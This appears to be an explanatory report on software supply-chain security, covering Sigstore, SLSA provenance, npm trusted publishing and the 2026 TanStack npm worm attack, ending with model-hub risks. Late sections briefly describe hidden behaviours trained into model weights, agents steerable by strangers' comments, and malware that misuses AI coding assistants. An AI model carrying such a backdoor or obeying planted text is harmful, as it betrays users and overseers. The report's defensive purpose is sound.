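Few people who installed XZ Utils had heard of Jia Tan, and even fewer could have found out who that was. Users normally have only a file and whatever records come with it. SolarWinds' customers could learn from its signature who had released Orion, but nothing about the source code behind it. Sigstore and SLSA are meant to give users better records. Sigstore is a free public service that lets publishers sign files under an identity that others can look up. SLSA defines a signed record of which source code and build service a file came from.

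### How Sigstore signs a file

The older way to sign software is to create a private key, guard it for years and somehow get the matching public key to every user. Maintainers lose such keys, thieves copy them, and users often can't tell whose key they have. Sigstore uses a key that exists only briefly and ties it to an account the publisher already has. When the maintainer of the date package signs a release, this happens:

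1. The maintainer's signing program creates a new private key and the matching public key.
2. The maintainer logs in to an account with a company such as Google or GitHub. The company issues an identity token, a short signed message that confirms who logged in. A build pipeline can get a token from its build service without a person present. That token identifies the repository and the workflow, which is a file listing the steps the service should run.
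3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate service. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The program signs the digest of the release with the private key and then deletes the key.
5. The program sends the signature, the digest and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and receives proof that the log contains them. It also obtains a trusted record of the time.

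The certificate has usually expired long before anybody installs the release, so the user's program checks that the recorded time of signing falls within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. A thief who recovered the key a day later could not use it, because any new signature would be recorded after the certificate had expired.

The user's program has to check that the signature matches the file and the public key, that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the signing time falls within the certificate's validity period, and that the log contains the entry. It also has to check that the identity in the certificate, including which company confirmed the login, is the one the user expects. This last check is easy to neglect, but the others are little use without it, because anyone with an email account can get a certificate and produce a valid signature for any file.

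### What the public log adds

Rekor computes a digest of each log entry, then of each neighboring pair of digests, and so on until a single digest is left. Changing any old entry would change that final digest. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the one neighboring digest needed at each stage. A log with a billion entries has about 30 stages, because 2^30 is roughly a billion, so the proof needs about 30 digests. A similar proof shows anyone who saved an earlier final digest that no existing entry has been changed or removed since then.

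Whoever runs such a log could rewrite it, but outsiders who had kept an older digest could notice. SLSA's description of these logs as guaranteed to be immutable is therefore slightly too strong.

The log also lets maintainers look for signatures under their own names. If the maintainer of the date package finds one she didn't make, somebody has taken over her account or Fulcio has issued a certificate by mistake. An attacker can't easily secretly sign a special version for one victim, because the victim's program requires proof that the signature is in the public log.

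The log helps only if somebody checks it, because it doesn't block signatures. It also usually holds a file's digest, not the file, so reading it doesn't show what the file does. The log would not have exposed Jia Tan, who would have signed the bad releases under the expected identity.

### What a SLSA record contains

A build service that follows SLSA produces provenance for each file it makes. If it built the date package, the record would contain roughly this:

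| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The name and digest of each finished file | The package file and its digest |
| Builder | The build service that ran the build | GitHub's hosted service |
| Build type | The kind of build, which determines how to read the inputs | A GitHub workflow |
| External parameters | Inputs that people outside the service chose | The repository, branch and workflow |
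| Internal parameters | Settings that the service chose itself | The type of machine |
| Resolved dependencies | Files the build fetched, as far as the service knows | The exact version of the source code |
| Run details | Information about this particular build | Start and finish times |

Under SLSA's guidance, users should check the external parameters most closely, because an attacker may control them. They should compare these parameters with expected values and reject any they don't recognize. Users don't need to check the internal parameters, since anyone who accepts the record already trusts the service. The list of dependencies can be incomplete even at SLSA's highest level.

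SLSA's current version, 1.2, has three build levels above Level 0. Level 1 requires a provenance record but doesn't require anyone to sign it, and SLSA's *Build*, a summary of the levels, describes this provenance as trivial to forge. The record still catches mistakes, such as a release built from code that never reached the public repository.

At Level 2, a hosted service must run the build, generate the record and sign it. A developer can no longer build the release on a laptop, and a user who checks the signature can detect tampering that happened after the build. SLSA says that forging a record may still be easy at this level, and that the requirement is likely to deter mostly people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

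Level 3, which SLSA intends for most releases, requires protection during the build as well. The service must set up a fresh environment for each build and keep its signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps. Builds must not be able to influence one another, for example by planting false files in a shared cache. GitHub says that attackers have commonly used caches to turn a minor flaw into access to the credentials that publish releases, and it has restricted which workflows can change a shared cache.

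A fresh environment would have hindered the SolarWinds intruders, whose tool stayed on the build server and waited for the next build. But Level 3 does not cover an attacker who controls the build service. Such an attacker could produce a record with a valid signature that lists the reviewed source code and the correct digest of a file with a back door. A draft of SLSA's next version adds a separate set of requirements, the Build Environment track, for detecting tampering with core parts of the build platform.

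### What the source track adds

The build levels concern how a service turns source code into a file. An older version of SLSA mixed in requirements for the source code, version 1.0 dropped them, and version 1.2 brought them back as a separate track with four levels. Level 1 requires a modern version control system, which stores every revision of the code. Level 2 requires a lasting history and a record of who made each change, when, and under which rules. At Level 3 the hosting system must enforce the organization's own rules, such as passing certain tests before a change goes in. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to protected branches. (A branch is one line of a project's development, and projects usually release from a protected one.)

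Level 4 resembles the second-person approval that XZ Utils lacked. Under SLSA, the hosting system also issues a signed summary of the level that a revision reached, so users don't have to take the project's word that somebody reviewed it. The summary covers only the period since the review rule took effect. If a project switches review off for a week, that period restarts from a new revision.

Under SLSA, an organization may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, from review by two humans. A trusted robot is automation whose identity and code no one person can influence alone. An AI agent that reads comments from strangers probably would not qualify, because its behavior can depend on what those strangers write.

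SLSA does not assess whether code is well written, and it offers little protection against a producer who means harm. A package's level also does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, so a Level 3 package can contain code with no provenance.

### Where in-toto and TUF fit

SLSA recommends that its records use a common format from in-toto, a framework for signed statements about how people and services made a piece of software. Each signed statement, called an attestation, identifies files by digest and makes a claim about them. SLSA provenance describes the build, and other attestations can list a program's components or report test results. In-toto can also check a longer process. The project's owner signs a plan of who should carry out each step, and the user's program compares the plan with signed records from those steps. Sigstore can supply all of these signatures.

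The Update Framework (TUF) deals with stale packages, which genuine signatures can't prevent. Suppose version 1.4 of the date package has a security flaw and version 1.5 fixes it, but a mirror keeps offering 1.4 as the latest. The old file's signature and provenance are still valid. Kalu and Davis count stale packages among the dangers of distributing software through registries and mirrors.

With TUF, the registry signs a list of its current files and their digests. It also signs a statement identifying the latest list, which soon expires. A mirror can keep supplying an old list, but it cannot produce a fresh statement, so the user's program notices once the old one expires. TUF also splits authority among several keys and can require, for example, three of five keyholders to approve a change to the most important keys. This limits the damage from a single stolen key, which the keyholders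 can replace. Sigstore uses TUF to give users the public keys of Fulcio and Rekor, which they need before they can check anything else.

### How strong the signatures are

All these records depend on signatures that nobody can forge. SLSA recommends ECDSA, a widely used signature method, with the P-256 curve or a stronger one. The private key is a secret number *d*, and adding a fixed, public point *G* on the curve to itself *d* times gives the public key, *Q* = *dG*. Computing *Q* from *d* is fast, but the best general method known for ordinary computers needs about 2^128 steps to recover *d* from *Q*. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about ten trillion years.

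P-256 belongs to a family of curves whose constants come from seed numbers that the US National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen seeds that gave it a backdoor. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) announced that an internal version of its AI model Claude had found, in under half an hour, that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026). This origin makes a deliberate weakness in these signatures much less plausible. The seeds were already public, and knowing their origin doesn't help anyone find a private key.

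Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, also from that October, sounds more threatening. It presents a faster way to solve 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables. Many researchers had assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with *n*, which is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI refuted it the same month with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Finding a private key can be written as such a puzzle, but the puzzle has to represent every intermediate step of the arithmetic on the curve, so a direct translation needs millions of variables, far more than the 256 bits of the key. Even a method that took only 2^√*n* steps would be slower than the existing attack, which takes about 2^128 steps, once *n* passed 16,384. The result does not by itself weaken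 ECDSA, though it is a reason to be a little less confident in unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

Attackers have had easier options anyway. The SolarWinds intruders and Jia Tan both got valid signatures on malicious files without breaking any cryptography.

### Checking one package

Suppose the web shop's developer demands that the date package, P, come from repository R through workflow W. The installer first checks that a build service on the developer's list signed the provenance and that the digest in it matches the downloaded file. Then it compares the repository and workflow in the record with R and W. The outcomes differ according to what an attacker did:

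| Release | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror swaps the file | Fails | The digest doesn't match |
| A thief uploads a file with a stolen npm token and no provenance | Fails | The developer requires a record |
| Someone writes a false record that lists R and W | Fails | No trusted build service signed it |
| Someone builds altered code from a copy of R | Fails | The genuine record lists the copy |
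| Someone builds P with another workflow in R | Fails | The genuine record lists the other workflow |
| A maintainer puts malicious code in R and releases it through W | Passes | The whole record is true |
| W includes a malicious dependency in P | Passes | The check covers only P |

The check would have rejected the release archives that Jia Tan assembled separately for the attack, but it would have accepted a back door that was entirely in the repository.

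The developer also needs to know what R and W should be, and SLSA suggests three ways to find out. The installer can accept the first version it sees and warn if a later one comes from somewhere else, the producer can announce the right values, or the package name can include the repository's address, as in the programming language Go. Accepting the first version is convenient, but it offers no protection if that version was malicious or the developer picked a look-alike package.

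A check can also be too loose. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, an analysis for Boost Security Labs (Proulx, 2026), describes an attack on Red Hat's npm packages on 1 June 2026. Attackers used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 packages containing a worm that stole credentials. They published from short-lived branches of the genuine project, using a counterfeit release workflow, and left the protected main branch untouched. npm accepted the releases because it checked the workflow's filename but not the branch. The provenance was valid and correctly listed the short-lived branch, but nobody checked that field. A user who required R, W and the main branch would have rejected these packages. Even that check is no guarantee. Malicious TanStack packages with valid provenance had already appeared on npm in May.

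### Trusted publishing

The Red Hat attackers used trusted publishing, a feature npm introduced in July 2025 to replace stored passwords and tokens. A maintainer registers the repository and the workflow's filename with npm. When the workflow runs, the build service issues a signed identity token, much as it would for Sigstore. npm compares the token with the registered details and, if they match, issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

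Even after a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, npm by default still accepts releases published manually or with older tokens, according to its documentation. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says instead that npm would then accept releases only from the authorized workflow. npm's documentation strongly recommends that maintainers disable the older tokens. Until they do, anyone who steals one can still use it to publish.

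Trusted publishing proves which workflow made a release, but it doesn't show that a person wanted the release to happen. To check this, npm has added staged publishing, in which the workflow submits a version and a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that nobody can approve a staged version until npm has finished scanning it for malware. Staged publishing might have stopped the Red Hat releases if the attackers had no access to a maintainer's second factor.

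Projects that can't use trusted publishing yet can create a token that only submits versions for approval, as GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) explains. Starting in January 2027, npm aims to stop tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing directly. The OpenJS Foundation favors manual publishing for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. Manual publishing is slower, but it leaves no automated release process for an attacker to take over.

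### The naming flaw of October 2026

npm's trusted publishing also had a flaw in how it identified repositories. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that the security company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month between them. An attacker could have published new versions without stealing any credential.

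GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same when the owner renames or transfers it, and includes that number in the identity token, but npm compared only the name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, its old name could become available, and npm would trust whoever registered it next. GitHub permanently retires some abandoned names if people had copied the repository often enough, and Bloom left those out of its count. Bloom tested the attack on its own package and repositories.

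GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) described registries as an extra layer of defense against this kind of takeover, because users get their packages from the registry rather than directly from a repository. Trusted publishing weakened that layer by making the registry depend on the repository's name.

In the date package example, a hijacked release would also have had valid provenance, listing a repository with the old name. A check that compared only names would have accepted the release, but one that compared the repository's permanent number would have rejected it, because the attacker's repository has a different number.

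Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and left six further messages unanswered. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing configuration now expires unless it is used to publish a release within 48 hours. That first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. npm also began rejecting identity tokens from workflow runs triggered by a comment, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

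The fix removes most of the danger, because a forgotten configuration no longer stays open for months. But a new one can still depend on a name for up to two days, and npm doesn't verify the details when a maintainer saves them. The flaw's reach is also not entirely clear. The Hacker News reports that it affected only configurations that had never published a release, but Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had tied a permanent identity to older configurations that had published one. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

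### Many can sign, but who checks?

A machine can install a package without checking its provenance, even if that provenance is perfect. Publishing provenance is easier than making sure it gets checked. npm adds it automatically to public packages that use trusted publishing from a public repository on GitHub or GitLab, but not to releases from private repositories or from CircleCI, another build service. PyPI has accepted attestations since 2024.

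Anyone can count the attestations on a public registry, but the share of installations that check them is much harder to measure, because the check happens on users' own machines and usually leaves no public trace. A rise in attestations therefore doesn't show that checks are rising too. Checks were unlikely at first because npm's check was a separate command that users had to remember to run, and pip did not check attestations when PyPI first accepted them. Kalu and Davis cite studies that found adoption of signing was also inconsistent, especially in open source, and they blame limited incentives and uneven tools.

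Kalu and Davis argue that signing still matters. They concede that it can be redundant when a user downloads directly from a well-protected registry, which has already checked the publisher's login. But that check doesn't help a company that installs the file from a package proxy a year later, or carries it on a disk to a network with no internet connection. A publisher's signature might also help when the registry itself fails. Intruders broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby programming language, in 2013, and in 2016 a bug there could have let someone replace certain packages.

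A signature can't protect people who don't check it, and according to SLSA, provenance does nothing unless somebody inspects it. Records that nobody checked beforehand can still help investigators after an attack. In the Red Hat case, investigators could see which branch the packages had come from, but this kind of information doesn't help a developer whose credentials have already been stolen.

The objection is weaker if a few services do the checking for everyone. Debian's install tool already verifies signed package lists automatically. SLSA recommends that registries compare provenance with the expected repository before they accept an upload, which would protect every user unless an attacker controls the registry. An organization can repeat the check at its package proxy. Relying on such services seems more realistic than persuading millions of developers to run an extra command, and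 Kalu and Davis's argument is strongest for these intermediaries.

AI agents make automatic checks more urgent. In Adebayo (2026), *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine in the organizations it studied, and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the naming flaw, though that package was not necessarily malicious. Kalu and Davis suggest that agents could check signatures before they use a package. An agent could do this every time, but someone still has to tell it that the date package should come from repository R.

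## TanStack, May 2026: malicious packages with valid provenance

Shai-Hulud, a family of worms (programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next), has been spreading through npm since September 2025. According to Akamai, an internet security company, the first version stole a victim's npm publishing token and used it to infect more packages. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, points out that the attacker has nothing left to do after the first infection.

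Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* reports that the first wave affected over 700 packages and cites an early count of 800 for the second wave in November. npm was about to revoke its oldest type of token on 9 December, and many maintainers had not yet moved to trusted publishing. Eriksen, in *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, thought the attackers wanted to attack once more before the deadline.

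An attack campaign that its makers called Mini Shai-Hulud began on 29 April 2026, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. The security company Socket suspects the group TeamPCP. On 11 May the campaign hit TanStack, a set of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. TanStack's release pipeline already used trusted publishing, so the attackers needed another way in.

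### Into the release through a stranger's pull request

TanStack's *Postmortem* gives an almost minute-by-minute timeline of the attack. On the morning of 11 May, a stranger opened a pull request. An automated job built the stranger's code to measure how the proposed change would affect the size of the finished library. Another job waited for a maintainer to approve the newcomer, which nobody did, but the measuring job ran under a setting that skips this approval. The stranger's code therefore ran on TanStack's build service and left altered files in a cache, which stores files that later jobs reuse to save time. About 40 minutes after opening the pull request, the stranger removed all its changes and closed it.

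Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, harmless change, which started the release job. The job fetched the altered files from the cache, so malicious code ran inside the genuine release pipeline. The code copied the short-lived identity token that the job needed for trusted publishing and used it to publish directly to npm. The job's own publishing step never ran because its tests had failed. A second harmless change started another release job, with the same result. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each.

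Whoever wrote the measuring job had seen some of the danger and given it read-only permissions, but those permissions don't control who can write to the cache. The security researcher Adnan Khan had described this type of cache tampering in 2024. TanStack admits it had not audited its jobs for the risky setting, although the risk had long been known. GitHub's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), also describes a chain of three known weaknesses: the setting, the shared cache and the exposed token. TanStack considers all three necessary to the attack, so fixing any one would have stopped it.

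### Discovery, removal and spread

At about 19:50 an outside researcher publicly reported the attack with a full technical analysis. By TanStack's timeline, this was about 30 minutes after the first malicious releases and 24 after the last, though TanStack gives the delay as 20 minutes in its summary. TanStack had no alarm of its own for unexpected releases. Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, credits the company's automated AI Package Analyst with detecting the attack.

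Removing the packages took longer because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, which was the case for nearly all the affected ones. TanStack could attach warnings to them, but it had to ask npm's security team to delete the files. npm did so later that evening, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. Until then, people could still install the packages.

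The malware ran during installation, collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, and then infected other packages that the victim maintained. TanStack did not know how many people had installed an affected version that day. In an advisory, GitHub told them all to treat the machine they had used as compromised and replace every credential accessible from it.

One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* dates the intrusion to 11 May. The security firm Mandiant, which began investigating on 1 June, found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users. The attackers therefore do not seem to have used the stolen credentials to spread the attack through Grafana's software.

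Published totals for the wave differ a lot, although TanStack and GitHub agree on 42 TanStack packages and 84 versions. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, gives the security companies' count on 12 May as at least 169 packages and 373 versions across npm and PyPI, and warns that the numbers were still changing. These include 65 packages from the automation company UiPath and others from the AI company Mistral. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) gives more than 400 packages on the same day, but Semgrep may have counted versions, since its figure is much closer to the other companies' version count. About 170 packages and 400 versions is probably the best summary of the first two days.

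According to Akamai, copies of the worm's source code appeared publicly on GitHub the day after the TanStack attack. The campaign continued later in May, when attackers used a compromised maintainer account to publish, within an hour, 639 malicious versions of packages from AntV, a set of charting tools (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*).

### What the provenance truthfully said

All 84 malicious versions had valid provenance. The records named GitHub's hosted service as the builder, TanStack's repository as the source, and its usual release workflow on the main branch. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the records were accurate because the malicious code was running in that workflow, on that service, when it published the packages.

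The signatures were valid because Sigstore received a genuine identity token. The token identified the release job, but not which program inside the job was using it. npm accepted the token on the same basis. A developer who required packages to come from the right repository, workflow and branch would have rejected the malicious packages in the later Red Hat attack, but accepted the ones from TanStack.

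These records identified the source, but they did not state, and could not show, that nothing else had influenced the build. Many users would have wrongly concluded from them that the packages contained only what the code on TanStack's main branch would produce.

### Had the standard failed?

Kurmi reported that the packages carried valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, the highest build level. If so, the attack would have been a serious failure of the standard. SLSA's maintainers replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which, unlike Level 3, doesn't require the build service to isolate builds from one another. They say a service that met the Level 3 requirements would have blocked this attack's route through the cache.

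This is a fair defense of the standard, which already contained the necessary rule, but it is less reassuring for users. A company that specializes in build security mistook Level 2 for Level 3, so an ordinary developer is unlikely to notice the difference. The SLSA project also concedes that the provenance did not protect anyone in this attack, and that the standard does not assess settings like the one that let the stranger's code run. GitHub's current route to Level 3 requires projects to build through a shared workflow, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow instead.

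Both release jobs failed, yet new packages appeared while they were running. This warning sign was visible outside the provenance, but the usual tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a job succeeded. SLSA suggests an alarm for this combination and says it would have exposed the attack within minutes. It also recommends independent rebuilding, since a builder with its own clean cache would have produced a different file. Rebuilding would work best for packages that already build reproducibly.

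In June, GitHub changed some of the defaults that the attack relied on. Its standard tool for fetching source code now refuses to fetch a stranger's code in commonly exploited situations unless the project explicitly allows it, and less trusted jobs can no longer write to a shared cache. Either change would have stopped the TanStack attack. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack also considered restricting who could send pull requests. That would have kept the attacker out, but many future maintainers of open-source projects start as strangers who send pull requests.

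### Waiting periods

A waiting period can protect users even when a malicious release has valid provenance, because it gives others time to find the malware before users install it. If defenders remove a release at time *T* after publication and a user's machine enforces a wait of *W*, the machine can install the release only during a window of length *T* − *W*, or not at all if *W* is at least as long as *T*.

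| Time until removal | No wait | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Exposed for 30 minutes | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| 33 days, the time XZ Utils' back door went unnoticed | Exposed for 33 days | Exposed for 32 days | Exposed for 26 days |

If npm had deleted TanStack's packages as soon as the researcher reported them, a one-day wait before installing would have left 23.5 hours to spare. Deletion took longer, but even deletion six hours after publication would have left 18 hours. A seven-day wait would have added no protection in this case. Against the slow attack, a one-day wait cuts exposure by 3% and a seven-day wait by 21%.

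The extra six days help only against attacks that last longer than a day, and most malicious packages on npm and PyPI don't, according to Douglas's figure. Some last far longer than any practical wait. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes a campaign that published eight malicious packages from August 2023 on and was not discovered until October 2026.

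In September 2025, attackers compromised debug and chalk, two very popular JavaScript packages. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the compromise affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have kept the malicious versions out.

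Waiting should also slow a worm. An infected package has to reach another maintainer's machine before the worm can steal that maintainer's credentials. If every machine waited a day, each round of infection through installed packages would take at least a day instead of minutes, and defenders could probably remove most infected packages before the second round. But according to Semgrep, the worm in the May wave no longer needed npm installations to spread, so waiting wouldn't slow every route.

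The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays genuine fixes. If version 1.5 of the date package repairs a security flaw, a seven-day wait leaves the web shop with the flawed version for another week. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, avoids this by exempting security updates from its three-day wait.

A waiting period is also easy to get wrong. *This week in package management* (2026) describes a contributor who had set one, but whose copy of the install tool pnpm was too old to support it. pnpm ignored the setting without a warning and installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The same article mentions a report that Dependabot's wait can fail if an attacker controls a version's publication date, and advises against treating that wait as a security control.

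### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

One objection is that a waiting period works only because other people don't use one. If everyone waited a week, nobody would notice the attack during that week, and it would begin on day eight.

The reply is that security companies' scanners download and examine new releases within minutes, whether or not anybody has installed them. A commenter on Hacker News who called waiting periods "mostly dumb" still favored them because they have little downside and give scanners more time. Two attacks support the reply. StepSecurity credits an automated scanner with detecting the TanStack attack, and Eriksen discovered the second Shai-Hulud wave in a queue of automated alerts about packages from the previous hour.

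The objection is stronger for attacks that people notice only when they use the software. Freund found the XZ Utils back door because logins on his own machines had become slow. If everyone had waited seven days to install it, and someone had still needed 33 days of use to notice, the discovery would have come on day 40, after the same 33 days of exposure. AWS reports that some malware now checks whether it is running on a real developer's machine and stays inactive in a scanner's test environment. Waiting therefore helps mostly against malware that scanners can recognize, which seems to include most of the fast-spreading kind.

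npm has scanned every new package before release since 28 July 2026. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says the scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the scan but doubts how much it will catch, because GitHub's existing technology was leaving hundreds of malicious packages online each day.

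An early result supports that doubt. In September, four packages carrying exactly the same malware as the AntV wave in May got through npm's scan, according to Woollacott. The malware's digest had been public for months. The security company Aikido caught the packages, which is a good argument for combining the registry's scan with a waiting period, so that other companies' scanners have time to catch what the registry missed.

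### Blocking code during installation

When a developer installed one of the malicious TanStack packages, an extra dependency fetched directly from GitHub instead of the npm registry started the malware. npm version 12 blocks both such dependencies and installation scripts by default. Either restriction should have kept the malware from starting during installation.

The install tools still differ in what they offer:

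| Install tool | Waiting period | Code that runs during installation |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Optional since February 2026 | Blocked by default since version 12, July 2026 |
| pnpm | 24 hours by default since version 11, April 2026 | Blocked by default since version 10, January 2025 |
| uv, for Python | Optional: users can exclude releases newer than a chosen date | Optional: users can refuse packages that need building on their machine |

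The dates for npm and pnpm come from blog.stephane-robert.info, according to which npm's waiting period was still off by default in July. Yarn and Bun, two other JavaScript tools, also offer a waiting period, according to Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration*. pnpm downloads from the same registry as npm, so an npm user and a pnpm user who install the same package at the same moment can get very different protection.

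A new default protects only people who have upgraded. In August 2026, a month after npm 12 came out, a worm called ChainDrop still used an installation script to start. It got into 2,212 releases of 444 packages, according to the Russian news report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026). Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) gives a similar number of packages, but Aikido counted more than 1,300, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Whichever count is right, many machines were probably still running the scripts.

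### Human approval and short-lived credentials

TanStack complained in its postmortem that nobody reviews individual releases under trusted publishing. Once a maintainer has set it up, any code that runs in the release job can publish. npm made staged publishing generally available eleven days after the attack. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), a project can now restrict its pipeline to queuing releases for a maintainer's approval.

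With that restriction in place, the attacker could have used the stolen token to queue 84 versions but not to release them. A maintainer would have seen two unexpected versions of each of 42 packages, from jobs that had failed. That should raise suspicion, although a maintainer who approves releases out of habit might miss it. Staged publishing would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had the authority to approve releases. It is also optional, so it doesn't protect users of projects that haven't turned it on.

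Short-lived credentials help against a different part of the attack, but a token that expires in minutes is little protection from a program that needs only seconds to use it. The token at TanStack was valid only briefly, but the attackers were already inside the pipeline and used it at once. ChainDrop's attackers also published their first malicious release through trusted publishing, after getting into the release pipeline of the keyv package. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traces the attack to a compromised GitHub account.

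The worm's later spread is another matter, because it depends on finding tokens that still work on the next victim's machine. ChainDrop searched more than 140 places for credentials and published new infected releases whenever it found an npm token. npm has been removing such tokens in stages:

- It revoked the old, long-lived type in December 2025. Logging in now gives a maintainer a session that expires after two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).
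- It plans to limit the remaining publishing tokens to seven days, under GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).
- Since July 2026, tokens that bypass the second login factor can no longer create other tokens or add maintainers. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that a thief could previously use one to take over an entire account.

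In June npm also began restricting the accounts of maintainers of important packages for 72 hours after an email address change or the use of a recovery code. This gives the owner time to notice a takeover before the attacker can publish anything.

PyPI requires a second login factor for every account that manages packages. It also supports trusted publishing, which uses tokens that expire after 15 minutes. These measures make stolen passwords less useful, but, like npm's tokens, they would not stop malicious code already running in a release job.

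### Did these attackers use AI?

There is some evidence that attackers have used AI, but none that an AI agent ran one of these attacks. In August 2025, shortly before the first Shai-Hulud wave, attackers compromised Nx, a popular set of build tools. Their malware used AI coding assistants already installed on victims' machines to search for files worth stealing. The attackers clearly used AI here, but people had planned the attack and the AI did one narrow task. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that a language model had written one of the scripts in the first Shai-Hulud worm. They based this on the script's comments and emojis, which are suggestive but not strong evidence.

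The malicious change in the TanStack attack listed "claude" as its author, which is also the name of Anthropic's AI model. This isn't evidence that an AI carried out the attack, because anyone can put any name on a change, and TanStack says the attackers made this identity up. The attackers' speed isn't evidence either, because an ordinary script can publish 84 versions in six minutes. TanStack also found that the attackers had copied part of their code, including a comment crediting its author, from an attack in March 2025.

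Amazon Web Services has medium confidence that one group linked to North Korea attacked debug, chalk, axios and a smaller package called typo-crypto. It bases this on reused code, shared techniques and the servers that controlled the malware. Amazon published the findings on 29 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Amazon links North Korea to open source software attacks*, and amended them on 11 August to clarify that the group had deceived maintainers only in the debug, chalk and axios attacks.

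The same article warns that attackers can now use generative AI to produce convincing code, documentation and fake maintainers in bulk. It also warns that they can register package names that AI assistants have made up, so that anyone who follows the assistant's advice installs malware. Amazon makes these points about attackers in general and does not say that the North Korean group used AI to make any of the four malicious packages.

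Cybersecurity Help's *Mastra AI supply chain attack linked to North Korean hackers* reports that Microsoft has blamed the same group for a June attack on packages belonging to Mastra AI. AI was part of the victim's business, and the attackers got in through a maintainer's npm account. ChainDrop altered the settings of AI coding assistants to stay on a machine, which shows that attackers see these tools as useful places to hide.

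## Model hubs and agent skills: files that run code or hide behavior

Developers also build on AI models that other people have trained. They usually download them from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face that hosts models and datasets. A model consists mostly of weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces, along with code and settings for using them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can put malware in the model's files, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. An attacker can also train a hidden behavior into the weights, in which case the files may contain no malicious code. Malware scanners are a sensible first defense against malicious code, but they can't find a behavior hidden in the weights.

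### Why loading a model can run code

Many developers save models in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild those objects when it opens the file. These instructions can include calls to functions in installed libraries. A normal file uses such calls to rebuild the model's tables of numbers, but a malicious file can use them to run commands on the computer while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

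Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to store model weights without any code. The file starts with a list of each table of weights, giving its name, dimensions, number type and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file, so it doesn't run commands that an attacker puts there. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, but safetensors gives attackers much less to exploit than a format that calls functions by design.

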